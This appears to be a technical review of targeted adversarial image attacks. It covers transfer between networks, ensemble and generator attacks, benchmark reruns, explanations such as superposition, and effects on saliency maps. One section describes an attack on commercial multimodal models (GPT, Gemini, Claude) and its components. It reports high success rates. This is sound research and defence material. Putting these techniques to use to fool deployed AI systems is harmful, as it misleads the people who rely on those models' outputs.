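In the conference slides for the same paper, Liang, Dai and colleagues (2025) give success rates for attacks built on DenseNet-121 and tested on ResNet-50. Diverse inputs reached 44.4%, object-based inputs 71.7%, clean feature mixup 83.9% and feature tuning mixup 85.6%. Running feature tuning mixup on several copies of the source network at once raised its rate to 87.6%. Mixing features therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and tuning the disturbance added relatively little. Tuning helped more against transformers. For attacks built on ResNet-50, it raised the average success rate across five transformers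 from 21.8% to 26.7% and the time per image from 1.39 to 1.54 seconds.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Feature tuning transferred much better between convolutional networks than to transformers, even in its strongest version, which uses several copies of the source network. Attacks built on DenseNet-121 succeeded on an average of 65% of images across six other convolutional networks (47.6% to 87.6%), compared with 22% across five transformers. The rate was 4.2% on ViT, the original vision transformer, and 43.4% on LeViT, which begins with convolutional layers and so may share more features with DenseNet-121.

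Attacks built on ViT also transferred better to networks of the same type, averaging 51% on four other transformers and 21% on five convolutional networks. Attacks built on LeViT, a hybrid of the two types, averaged 73% on four transformers and 54% on seven convolutional networks. An attacker who doesn't know which type the victim uses would therefore do better with a hybrid like LeViT than with either pure type.

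### Attacking several source networks at once

An ensemble attack minimises the average loss over several source networks, so it favours perturbations that work on all of them. Zhao and colleagues built attacks using ResNet-50 alone and using four ResNets of different depths, then tested both on DenseNet-121. The ensemble raised the success rate from 75.9% to 99.4% at a budget of 16/255 and from 44.5% to 92.6% at 8/255, so the extra source networks helped more at the smaller budget.

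An attack optimised on an ensemble can still overfit to the ensemble's members. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on four convolutional networks together, and four unseen transformers misclassified 32% to 68% of the resulting images. A targeted attack using the same basic ensemble method succeeded on less than 1% of images on each transformer, even though it ran for 300 steps instead of ten. It reached the target almost every time on three convolutional networks, so the optimisation had worked.

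### Training a generator for each target

All these methods search for a new perturbation for every image. A generator, which is a network trained to produce perturbations, needs only one forward pass per image. Naseer and colleagues trained one generator per target class, each on 50,000 ordinary photographs and 1,300 photographs of the target class. An attacker who wanted to target any ImageNet label would need 1,000 generators.

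"On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations" attributes poor transfer to reliance on class boundaries, so its method doesn't use the target label in training. Instead, it trains a generator to make the source network's outputs for perturbed photographs match the distribution of its outputs for real photographs of the target class. Training also uses rotated, cropped and recoloured copies of the photographs. With VGG-19 as the source network, the method made a WideResNet assign the target label to 32.63% of images, about four times the rate of the best earlier generator.

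Weng and colleagues later repeated the training with ordinary cross-entropy instead of distribution matching, leaving the other settings unchanged. The source network was ResNet-50 and the budget was 16/255. On DenseNet-121, distribution matching reached 81.64% and cross-entropy 78.96%, but cross-entropy with $T = 5$ reached 90.55%. Since a loss built on class boundaries can do better, avoiding those boundaries is not what makes generators transfer well.

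Generators do not always beat direct attacks. Zhao and colleagues compared Naseer's generators with a direct attack using the target-logit loss, transferring both from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. The generators succeeded slightly more often at a perturbation budget of 16/255 (79.6% to 75.9%), but less often at 8/255 (37.5% to 44.5%). Zhao and colleagues suspect that the generators draw patterns typical of the target class, which require larger perturbations than a small budget allows.

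### Which gains survive a common test

Most of these rates come from the methods' inventors, who chose different networks and settings. Wang and colleagues reran many of the attacks under the same conditions. The table gives the success rates they measured, in percent, for attacks built on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. The first column of numbers is for ResNet-50 itself, and the others are for unseen networks.

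| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | 100.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| Target logit | 57.2 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 2.4 | 10.5 |
| Logit calibration | 56.5 | 21.9 | 20.9 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Feature fine-tuning | 97.3 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| Clean feature mixup | 99.1 | 54.2 | 46.9 | 21.6 | 46.0 |
| Object-based inputs | 98.8 | 21.3 | 28.9 | 5.4 | 16.9 |
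| Everywhere Attack | 99.8 | 64.2 | 44.5 | 23.0 | 54.7 |
| L2T | 100.0 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 41.5 | 84.3 |

Feature fine-tuning adjusts a finished adversarial example to strengthen the target's features in a middle layer. The Everywhere Attack attacks many small regions of the image at once. L2T is an input transformation designed for untargeted attacks.

Feature mixing still helps. Clean feature mixup reached the target on VGG-16 more than twice as often as object-based inputs, although both almost always succeeded on the source network. The gain from logit calibration disappears, with success rates within two points of those for the target-logit loss on all four unseen networks. In Wang and colleagues' results, Po+Trip and feature fine-tuning both do worse than the target-logit loss, although their commentary describes both as improvements on it.

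L2T beats every attack in the table that was designed for targeted use, on all four unseen networks. On these figures, a good transformation borrowed from untargeted work is a better choice than a targeted design, although the commentary again favours targeted designs and calls the Everywhere Attack the state of the art. M3D, the best generator in the benchmark, did better than L2T on VGG-16, with 89.2%, but worse on the other three networks.

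The two logit rows should be read with caution because the benchmark may understate what the target-logit loss can do. The target-logit attack reached its target on only 57.2% of images on ResNet-50 itself, where an attack with full access should almost always succeed. This low rate limits how often the attack can transfer. Its success rate on VGG-16, 22.8%, is also far below the 62.7% that Zhao and colleagues measured with the same source network, budget and number of steps. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues used momentum alone as the default base for most methods, without the random resizing that Zhao and colleagues found important. Another is that Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights, which are harder to attack.

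At least one other result looks wrong. An untargeted method called OPS appears to reach the target on 45.2% of images on an adversarially trained network, where no other input transformation exceeds 0.2%. Untargeted attacks on that network score between 40% and 50% in the same review, so the OPS figure probably counts all errors, including those that miss the target.

### Closed multimodal models

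Multimodal language models are harder to score than classifiers because they answer in free text. Liang and colleagues used ViT to build adversarial images, then asked each model a yes-or-no question about whether the image was a photo of the target class. Of 100 images, 27 succeeded on GPT-4o and 45 on Claude 3.5. Because the question names the target, a model could say yes to an image it would not describe that way unprompted.

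Jia and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the question did not name the target. As before, an attack counted as successful if GPT-4o gave the model's descriptions of the adversarial image and the target photograph a similarity score of at least 0.5 out of 1. These success rates are therefore not comparable with those for ImageNet labels.

The attack, IAU-FOA, combines several remedies that work on classifiers. It uses an ensemble of five public image networks and gives more weight to those on which the adversarial image is moving towards the target fastest. It makes the image's overall features resemble the target photograph's, then groups the features of individual patches into ten clusters and matches these to the target's clusters. At each step, it averages the gradient over five copies of the image with different brightness and random colour shifts.

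The table shows the percentage of the 1,000 photograph pairs on which IAU-FOA and two strong earlier attacks succeeded. All three attacks had a budget of 16/255. Jia and colleagues tested the five newest models (Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models) in August 2026.

| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.6 | 67.5 | 78.9 |
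| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5 | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3 | 39.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5 | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6 | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0 | 62.1 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |

Each model's output matched the attacker's target on more than half the pairs. Newer models were not consistently harder to attack. The three GPT-5.6 models were harder to attack than GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 5 was harder than Opus 4.8, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was easier than both older Gemini models.

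The scoring is lenient, since a rating of 0.5 requires only that the descriptions share a main subject. But chance resemblance explains very little of the rates in the table, because an older attack called COA, scored the same way, succeeded on at most 0.2% of pairs on the six closed models in the main comparison.

Jia and colleagues also tested the attack with parts switched off, using 100 pairs on each of those six models. The full attack averaged 85.5%, compared with 67.5% without the changes in brightness and colour and 69.2% without patch matching. The 100 pairs were easier than the full set, on which the full attack averaged 75.0% and the two earlier attacks also did about ten points worse.

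Jia and colleagues chose three of the attack's settings, including the number of clusters, by testing them on the same six commercial models they attacked. An attacker with no access to the victim model could not do this, although the choice of cluster number changed the average by at most about six points. Simple image processing gave limited protection. On the 100 pairs, JPEG compression lowered the average from 85.5% to 80.3%, and replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%.

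## What the perturbation changes inside the classifier, and why so little is enough

A targeted attack with a budget of 4/255 shifts each pixel value by at most 1.6% of its range. It can still make the classifier assign a probability of almost 100% to a class it had ranked near the bottom.

### The logits during an attack

In this invented example with round numbers, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a beagle, and PGD then perturbs the photograph to push the output towards "ostrich". Each cell gives a logit and the resulting probability. The other 996 classes have logits low enough to ignore.

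| Stage | Beagle | Basset | Foxhound | Ostrich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14 (84.4%) | 12 (11.4%) | 11 (4.2%) | 2 (0.0005%) |
| Halfway | 11 (39.9%) | 10 (14.7%) | 9 (5.4%) | 11 (39.9%) |
| End | 9 (0.0017%) | 9 (0.0017%) | 8 (0.0006%) | 20 (99.996%) |

The beagle's probability falls from 84.4% to almost nothing, mostly because the logit of the target class, "ostrich", rises. The beagle's own logit only falls from 14 to 9, and if "ostrich" were not one of the classes, the classifier would still give "beagle" 42% at the end.

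The target's probability depends only on its lead over each other class:

$$P_t = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\ne t} e^{-(S_t-S_k)}}$$

If the target class has only one serious rival, a logit lead of 9.2 gives it a probability of 99.99%, and each further 2.3 divides the remaining probability by ten. Even against 999 equally strong rivals, a lead of 16.1 gives 99.99%. An attacker can therefore pass 99.99% by continuing the attack after the label flips. This is usually possible on an undefended network because the flip uses only part of the perturbation budget.

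When the target class takes nearly all the probability, the other classes in the top five have very little. In the attack on the dog photograph, no class but "Persian cat" kept more than 0.06%. The order of these other classes still depends on their logits. If $h$ is the list of final features and $w_c$ is the last layer's weights for class $c$, a change $\Delta h$ in the features changes that class's logit by $w_c \cdot \Delta h$. An attack from source class $s$ to target class $t$ that moves the features along $w_t - w_s$ therefore raises the logits of classes whose weights resemble the target's and lowers those of classes whose weights resemble the source's. If the attack changes "beagle" to "ostrich", the logits of other birds should rise and those of other dogs should fall.

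Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give an example from a small vision transformer. An attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". For each class $c$ other than the source $s$ and target $t$, they used the last layer's weights to predict the attack's effect as $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$, then compared this with the effect of the pixel changes. In networks whose last layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the correlation was only 0.16 on CIFAR-10 and 0.34 on CIFAR-100, so these weights are a poor guide to which other classes move.

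### Why high confidence is no sign of a natural image

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all of them changes no probability. A probability of 99.99% means that one logit exceeds the others by a wide margin. The formula has no term that measures whether the image resembles anything in the training set.

Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, showed that targeted attacks also work far from natural images. He optimised a perturbation $P$ to make a ResNet-50 label a picture of a bird "nematode" at every whole multiple from $P$ to $60P$. The label held up to about $160P$, although the picture became more and more corrupted. Another perturbation, multiplied by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, made the model assign a picture of an airplane to five chosen classes in turn. Images of pure random noise were about as easy to push into chosen classes as photographs.

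### How the change grows from layer to layer

To follow a perturbation through a network, researchers run the clean and the altered image and compare the features at each layer. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured the relative change at layer $l$, where $f_l$ stands for that layer's features and the norm adds up absolute values:

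$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x') - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

On Inception-v3, averaged over 30 images, this ratio grew through the layers and ended far higher for adversarial images than for images with random noise.

Attempts to clean the images show that the size of the pixel change matters little. At a budget of 16/255, one denoising network cut the average distance to the clean image from 0.0437 to 0.0164. The classifier's accuracy barely changed, at 13.8% compared with 14.4% without cleaning, because later layers amplified the remaining noise. A second denoiser, trained to restore the clean image's logits instead of its pixels, left more pixel noise than the attack had added, yet accuracy rose to 69.2%. The attack did not take either denoiser into account, so these figures describe how errors spread, not how strong the defence is.

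Other early studies reported the same growth. *A Data-driven Adversarial Examples Recognition Framework via Adversarial Feature Genome* (2018) found small differences in the shallow layers and larger ones in the deeper layers for every attack it tested. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) examined feature maps from the middle of a ResNet-50 and found that adversarial images, made with a perturbation budget of 16/255, produced strong activations in regions that contained nothing relevant.

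*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that the features of clean and adversarial images follow substantially different distributions in the early layers, and that later layers amplify the difference. It concludes that the early layers are responsible for the classifier's susceptibility to attack.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured where the growth takes place. If layer $k$ has $D_k$ features $z_k$, the change there and its growth over the next step are

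$$d_k = \frac{\|z_k(x') - z_k(x)\|_2^2}{D_k}, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For each step they set an upper limit from harmless changes (random crops, flips and noise). They then tested untargeted attacks on four networks and three datasets. On average, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at one step or more, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly changed ones. The step with the largest growth varied:

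| Networks | Most frequent place of largest growth | Its share of summed growth |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets, CIFAR-10 | Final features to logits | 76–90% |
| VGGs, CIFAR-10 | Final features to logits | 63–67% |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | Third to fourth block | 51–60% |
| VGGs, CIFAR-100 | Fourth to fifth block | 78–80% |
| ResNets, ImageNet | Third to fourth block | 71–76% |
| VGGs, ImageNet | Input to first block | 53–78% |

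The change therefore doesn't always grow fastest near the output. On ImageNet, the VGG networks amplified it most in their first block, which fits the 2021 finding about early layers.

The shares, which average 70%, make the growth look more concentrated than it is. Growth factors multiply from layer to layer, but Yun and colleagues add them. With factors of 10, 2 and 2, the largest makes up 71% of the sum but only 62% of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. Yun and colleagues also report the shares only for attacked images, so some of the concentration may come from steps that enlarge any change.

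Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, counted features instead of measuring distances. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, on ResNet-18. They then counted the active features in 100,000 images per condition:

| Layer | Clean | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
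| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

The one-step attack disturbs more features than PGD at the first layer, but its effect has almost disappeared by the last stage. PGD starts with a smaller disturbance and ends with 2.8 times as many active features as the clean image. Its repeated gradient steps produce changes that persist through the later layers. Part of that increase may be an artefact, since an autoencoder may need extra features to describe activations unlike those it was trained on.

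### How close the late features come to the target class

By the last layers, an adversarial image's features have moved away from those of its original class. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) found that they lie among the features of incorrect classes in the deep layers. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared them with the features of real ImageNet photographs from the original and target classes. Many adversarial images were far from the photographs of their original class, and the great majority were much closer to the target class than the two classes were to each other on average.

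Even an outlier can easily pass this test. If the two classes are 10 units apart on average, and real photographs of the target class are 5 units from each other, an adversarial image 7 units from those photographs passes. The 2017 paper itself concludes that the features of adversarial images are inconsistent with those of real ones. An ordinary targeted attack only has to move the features past the boundary of the target class. It does not have to place them where real examples lie.

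*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes an attack by Sabour and others that uses no target label. The attacker changes one photograph, within an L∞ budget, until its features at a chosen layer resemble those of a second photograph. When Sabour and others reconstructed pictures from the altered photograph's features, the results looked like the second photograph, although the altered photograph still looked like the original.

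### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the best-known explanation in 2014. Classifiers behave almost linearly, and in a linear model many tiny changes add up. Suppose that the gradients of the target's and the source's logits differ by 0.001 on average across an image's 150,528 values, and that the budget is 4/255. If every value moves in the helpful direction, the logit gap shifts by

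$$\frac{4}{255} \times 150{,}528 \times 0.001 \approx 2.4$$

The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the differences have the same magnitude, the typical shift is $\frac{4}{255} \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.006, which is 388 times smaller than the shift from the adversarial perturbation. This explains why visible random noise can leave a photograph's label unchanged while an invisible adversarial perturbation changes it.

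A shift of 2.4 is enough to overturn a close decision. The beagle example needed a shift of 23, from 12 behind to 11 ahead, which requires an average difference of about 0.01.

More pixels help the attacker only if the classifier's weights do not shrink to match, or if the attacker gains values to set independently, so the number of pixels cannot be the whole explanation. For example, if an image's width and height are doubled by repeating each pixel four times, a linear classifier can give the same logits with a quarter of the weight on each copy, and the largest possible shift stays the same. Fort tested the second possibility by adding perturbations at different resolutions and then rescaling the images for the same network. At higher resolutions, one perturbation could make the network misclassify more images with a smaller maximum change.

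Measurements, including those made for MALT, support the claim that classifiers are nearly linear over short distances, but linearity alone does not make a classifier vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues built an entirely linear network for an artificial task in which each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. They could therefore recompute the correct label after any perturbation. When the network had one internal dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested, because every perturbation that changed the prediction also changed the correct label. When the network had fewer internal dimensions than classes, it was still linear, but attacks succeeded.

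### Useful patterns that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to what they call non-robust features, which are patterns in photographs that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. People do not notice these patterns, but a network trained only for accuracy uses them like any others. On this account, a perturbation towards "ostrich" adds real evidence for "ostrich" that only the network picks up.

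The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trained a network on photographs whose labels look wrong. Each CIFAR-10 training photograph was altered by a targeted attack towards a randomly chosen class, then relabelled with that class. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat", with only the perturbation linking it to that label. A new network trained on these pictures alone classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, when guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, every class had one fixed wrong target, so a network that relied on the visible content would misclassify the test photographs. The network trained on this version still classified 43.7% of them correctly.

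Perturbations must therefore contain information about the target class that carries over to real photographs. The source of this information is less certain, because the perturbations were made with a trained network and the second network may partly have learned what the first had encoded. Gorton and Lewis propose a similar explanation, in which an attack triggers interfering combinations of circuits that are useful on real images.

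Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, dispute the claim that these patterns are meaningless to people. They computed a single perturbation for an entire source class, such as one that makes the classifier label ostriches as German shepherds without changing its labels for jellyfish. These perturbations, which have to work on many images, showed regular geometric patterns, and a modified version of the method produced recognisable features of the target class. They argue that perturbations computed for a single image look like noise because they depend on that image's details.

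This weakens the claim that networks and people respond to entirely different things, but non-robust features are still needed as part of the explanation. The version that produced the clearest pictures was no longer designed to fool the network, and it concentrated the perturbation on regions that strongly activated the deeper layers. Small perturbations made for single images contain enough information to train a classifier, whether or not larger, more general perturbations look like dogs.

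### The class regions around an image

One possible explanation is geometric. The classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions by class. If every photograph lies close to regions of other classes in some direction, an attacker only has to find that direction.

Fort tested how many such regions there are by optimising a single perturbation $P$ for a whole batch of images. He chose a random target class for each image, added the same $P$ to all of them, and minimised the average cross-entropy over the batch. On ResNet-50, at 224 by 224 pixels, every image reached its target in batches of up to about 160 images. In larger batches, more images reached their targets in total, but some did not. Networks trained on random labels were easier to attack this way, and ensembles of networks were harder.

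From these counts he estimated the number of regions. Suppose that $N$ confident regions surround each image and that each belongs to one of $C$ classes at random. A perturbation then hits the right class on all $n$ images with probability $(1/C)^n$, so a successful one should exist if

$$N \ge C^{\,n}$$

With 1,000 classes and 100 images, $N$ is $10^{300}$. Fort writes the estimate as $10^{O(100)}$, since only the rough size of the exponent matters. He concludes that adding all the neighbouring adversarial images to the training set cannot work as a defence.

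The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that regions are random. The same attacks are possible in a simpler model, where the classifier is exactly linear around each image, with gradients that differ between images. The perturbation must make each image's target class score higher than the 999 other classes, which is 999 linear conditions per image. For 150 images, that makes 149,850 conditions on 150,528 pixel values. If the conditions are linearly independent and the perturbation can be any size, a solution always exists. Yet each image in this model has at most 1,000 regions around it, one for each class.

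Another of his experiments is stronger evidence that real networks divide a class into many separate regions. He optimised two perturbations to span a plane of images around a picture of a biplane. On that plane, the images the network labelled "laptop" spelled "AGI", those it labelled "turtle" outlined a tortoise, and the background was labelled "daisy". A linear classifier could not produce separate letters, because it would also label every image on a straight line between two "laptop" images as "laptop".

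These results do not show how crowded the space is within an ordinary perturbation budget, because the attacks on many images changed some pixels by well over 8/255, even at the highest resolution.

### Features that share directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed a cause inside the network that could connect the other explanations. A layer with 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, but a network may need to represent thousands of features. It can fit them by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 final features, so the directions for its classes can't all be at right angles.

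Overlap between features does little harm on natural images because only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many. Suppose 200 features each overlap with the target's direction by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1. Each feature adds only 0.01 to the target, but together they add 2. This is the linear argument applied to features instead of pixels, and the attacker can exploit the same effect at every layer.

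Elhage and colleagues showed that such attacks work on toy networks. In 2025, Gorton and Lewis extended this work by testing stronger attacks on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The networks became more vulnerable as superposition increased, except that vulnerability dipped where features settled into pairs with opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet-18, and they accept that other causes may contribute.

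On their artificial task, Stevinson and colleagues found that PGD's perturbations closely matched the ones they derived from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match supports their explanation less than it seems to, because in a linear network their formula is the gradient of the logit gap, which PGD follows anyway. The better evidence is that adversarial examples disappeared when every class had its own dimension, which removed the overlaps they proposed as the cause.

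Their theory also helps explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on strongly correlated inputs had nearly the same arrangement of features, and 98% of attacks transferred between them. With uncorrelated inputs, the arrangements differed and only 5% transferred.

The support from image classifiers is more limited. When Stevinson and colleagues compressed the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on the other classes rose from 0.16 to 0.89, but accuracy on clean images fell from 89% to 59%. Strong weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79 without an explicit bottleneck. Attacks also succeeded on the networks where the correlation was only 0.16, so overlap between the classes in the last layer cannot be the main cause there. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition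 is sufficient for adversarial examples, not necessary.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to link superposition to non-robust features. He used the same kind of toy network, but multiplied the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6 to make them strong, and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak, so that they stood for non-robust features. Networks trained on adversarial examples dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, while networks trained normally dropped none at two of those levels.

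The set-up makes this outcome likely. The perturbations had an L2 length one tenth of the average input's, or roughly 1 for these data, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2. An attack could therefore be several times larger than any weak feature, and a network gains little by representing a signal that the attacker can always overwrite. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe help distinguish classes, whereas these toy networks only reconstruct their inputs. Elimadi acknowledges the difference and proposes repeating the test on real classifiers with sparse autoencoders.

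## How saliency maps change when the label is attacked

A targeted attack changes the features in a network's late layers, and most saliency maps depend on those features or on gradients that pass through them. The maps should therefore change too, even when the attacker's loss doesn't include them. Two early studies had conflicting results on whether Grad-CAM still highlights the original objects after the attack.

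### Grad-CAM on a photograph of a dog and a cat

Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$, and "tiger cat" ended at $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the correct animals after the change, so the researchers describe Grad-CAM as robust to adversarial noise.

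This is a true-class comparison with two true classes instead of one. It does not include the map for "airliner", which a user would normally ask for after seeing that label. It also includes only one photograph and omits the attack's name and budget.

The network could still have evidence for the animals despite their tiny probabilities. A probability of $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$ for "boxer" only means that its logit is about 46 lower than the logit for "airliner", and the attack could have produced most of that gap by raising "airliner". The attack did change the evidence for at least one of the animals, because the logit for "boxer" started above the logit for "tiger cat" and ended almost 9 below it.

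Both maps can stay in place despite such changes because a heatmap shows where the support for a class lies, and most software rescales it so that the strongest region is always brightest. If an attack halved every activation and left the gradients unchanged, every value in the Grad-CAM map would halve, and the rescaled heatmap would look the same. The map is also coarse. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 positions, each covering a block of about 16 by 16 pixels, so a small shift would be hard to see.

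### PGD on small photographs

Kotyan and Vargas (2021) made all three comparisons in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*. They attacked a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 using PGD with an L∞ budget, and computed gradient and Grad-CAM maps. They do not say whether the attack was targeted, so "target class" here means the wrong class that the network predicted.

| Comparison | Gradient map after PGD | Grad-CAM map after PGD |
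|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | Spread out around the object | Stayed in the same region |
| True class | Spread out | Strongly distorted |
| Target class | Spread out | Moved close to where the true-class map had been |

Kotyan and Vargas tested an earlier hypothesis that adversarial examples work by diverting the network to another part of the image. Their Grad-CAM results for PGD do not fit it well. The map for the predicted class highlighted the object both before and after the attack, so a user who looked only at that map would have seen no diversion. They write that PGD leaves the region of interest intact and works by manipulating activations inside the network.

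The gradient maps are harder to interpret. Kotyan and Vargas computed them with guided backpropagation, which separates classes poorly, so it is unsurprising that the maps for the true and target classes spread out together. The researchers also did not test random noise of the same size as the attack, so some of the spreading might have happened without an attack.

For the true class, the Grad-CAM result contradicts the one on VGG-16. Both results are based on a few example images, and Kotyan and Vargas show only two PGD examples in each figure. The networks and image sizes also differ. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels and the object often fills most of the frame, so there is little background for the highlighted region to move to. The two studies also appear to have taken gradients of different quantities, which alone could produce the disagreement.

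### Maps of the probability and maps of the logit

Selvaraju and colleagues compute Grad-CAM from the logit. In the formulas of Kotyan and Vargas, both kinds of map use the gradient of the network's output $g(x)$, which they define as the class probabilities. For the source class, the softmax derivative from earlier is

$$\nabla P_s = P_s\Big(\nabla S_s - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k\Big)$$

After a successful targeted attack, $P_t$ is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0. The sum is then almost equal to $\nabla S_t$, which gives

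$$\nabla P_s \approx P_s\,(\nabla S_s - \nabla S_t)$$

The attack therefore shrinks this gradient through the factor $P_s$, by about $10^{19}$ times if the probability falls as far as it did for "boxer". It also makes the part in brackets a comparison between the source and target classes, which is positive where brightening a pixel helps the source more and negative where it helps the target more. A pixel that supports both classes equally gets a score of zero, however strongly it supports the source.

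With only two classes, the result is exact:

$$\nabla P_s = P_s P_t\,(\nabla S_s - \nabla S_t) = -\nabla P_t$$

The gradients for the true and target classes are then equal in size and opposite in sign, so a plain gradient map that drops the signs would be identical for both classes. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, show that the gradients of two log-probabilities also lie along the gradient of the logit difference.

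The same thing happens in Grad-CAM, because averaging gradients over positions does not change how they combine. Let $U_c = \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k$ be the map for class $c$ computed from its logit, before the last step removes negative values. After the attack, the map computed from the source's probability is approximately

$$P_s\,(U_s - U_t)$$

Suppose a network has two classes and a map with two positions, one on the object and one on the background. As in a class activation map, the values at the two positions add up to the logit. The probability maps below are in thousandths.

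| Image and class | Logit map: object, background | Probability map: object, background |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, source | 10, 1 | 17.3, −2.5 |
| Clean, target | 3, 2 | −17.3, 2.5 |
| Attacked, source | 7, 1 | −5.5, −0.9 |
| Attacked, target | 13, 2 | 5.5, 0.9 |

All four logit maps are strongest on the object, and the source class keeps most of its support there after the attack, as the boxer and the cat did on VGG-16. In the probability maps, however, the source class's map no longer highlights the object, and the target class's map moves from the background onto it. The map for the predicted class stays on the object throughout. Kotyan and Vargas report these three results for Grad-CAM.

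The example shows that their pattern could arise even if the logit maps stayed on the object, but it doesn't prove that this happened. Authors sometimes write a formula with probabilities but run code that uses logits, and PGD may have damaged the source's features on this network as well. Recomputing the maps from the logits would settle the question, since a map that lost the object only because of the comparison with the target would then show it again.

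The choice of quantity also affects maps of clean images. When the classifier is confident in the correct label, that label's probability map shows its advantage over the labels with the most remaining probability. For a photograph of a beagle, these might be "basset" and "foxhound". After an attack towards "ostrich", the same formula compares "beagle" with "ostrich", so the map can change even if the pixels that support "beagle" are the same as before.

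### How much the maps change on average

Two other studies report averages over a test set instead of displaying pictures. Both use the untargeted fast gradient sign method, so they show how maps respond to adversarial perturbations in general. Neither reports which class the Grad-CAM maps were for.

Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, trained five convolutional networks to recognise 50 people from photographs of their faces. They compared the Grad-CAM maps of clean and attacked photographs using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how well two pictures match in local brightness, contrast and pattern. They converted it into a dissimilarity score:

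$$D = \frac{1-\text{SSIM}}{2}$$

Identical maps score 0. The attacker built every perturbation on ResNet-50, so the results for the other four networks come from transfer.

| Network | $D$ at ε = 0.01 | $D$ at ε = 0.1 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.01 | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.099 | 0.127 | 91.9% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.128 | 0.292 | 90.5% | 91.9% | 70.6% |
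| ResNet-101 | 0.085 | 0.262 | 90.9% | 92.2% | 61.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.161 | 0.296 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 25.3% |
| Xception | 0.162 | 0.280 | 92.6% | 92.6% | 56.4% |

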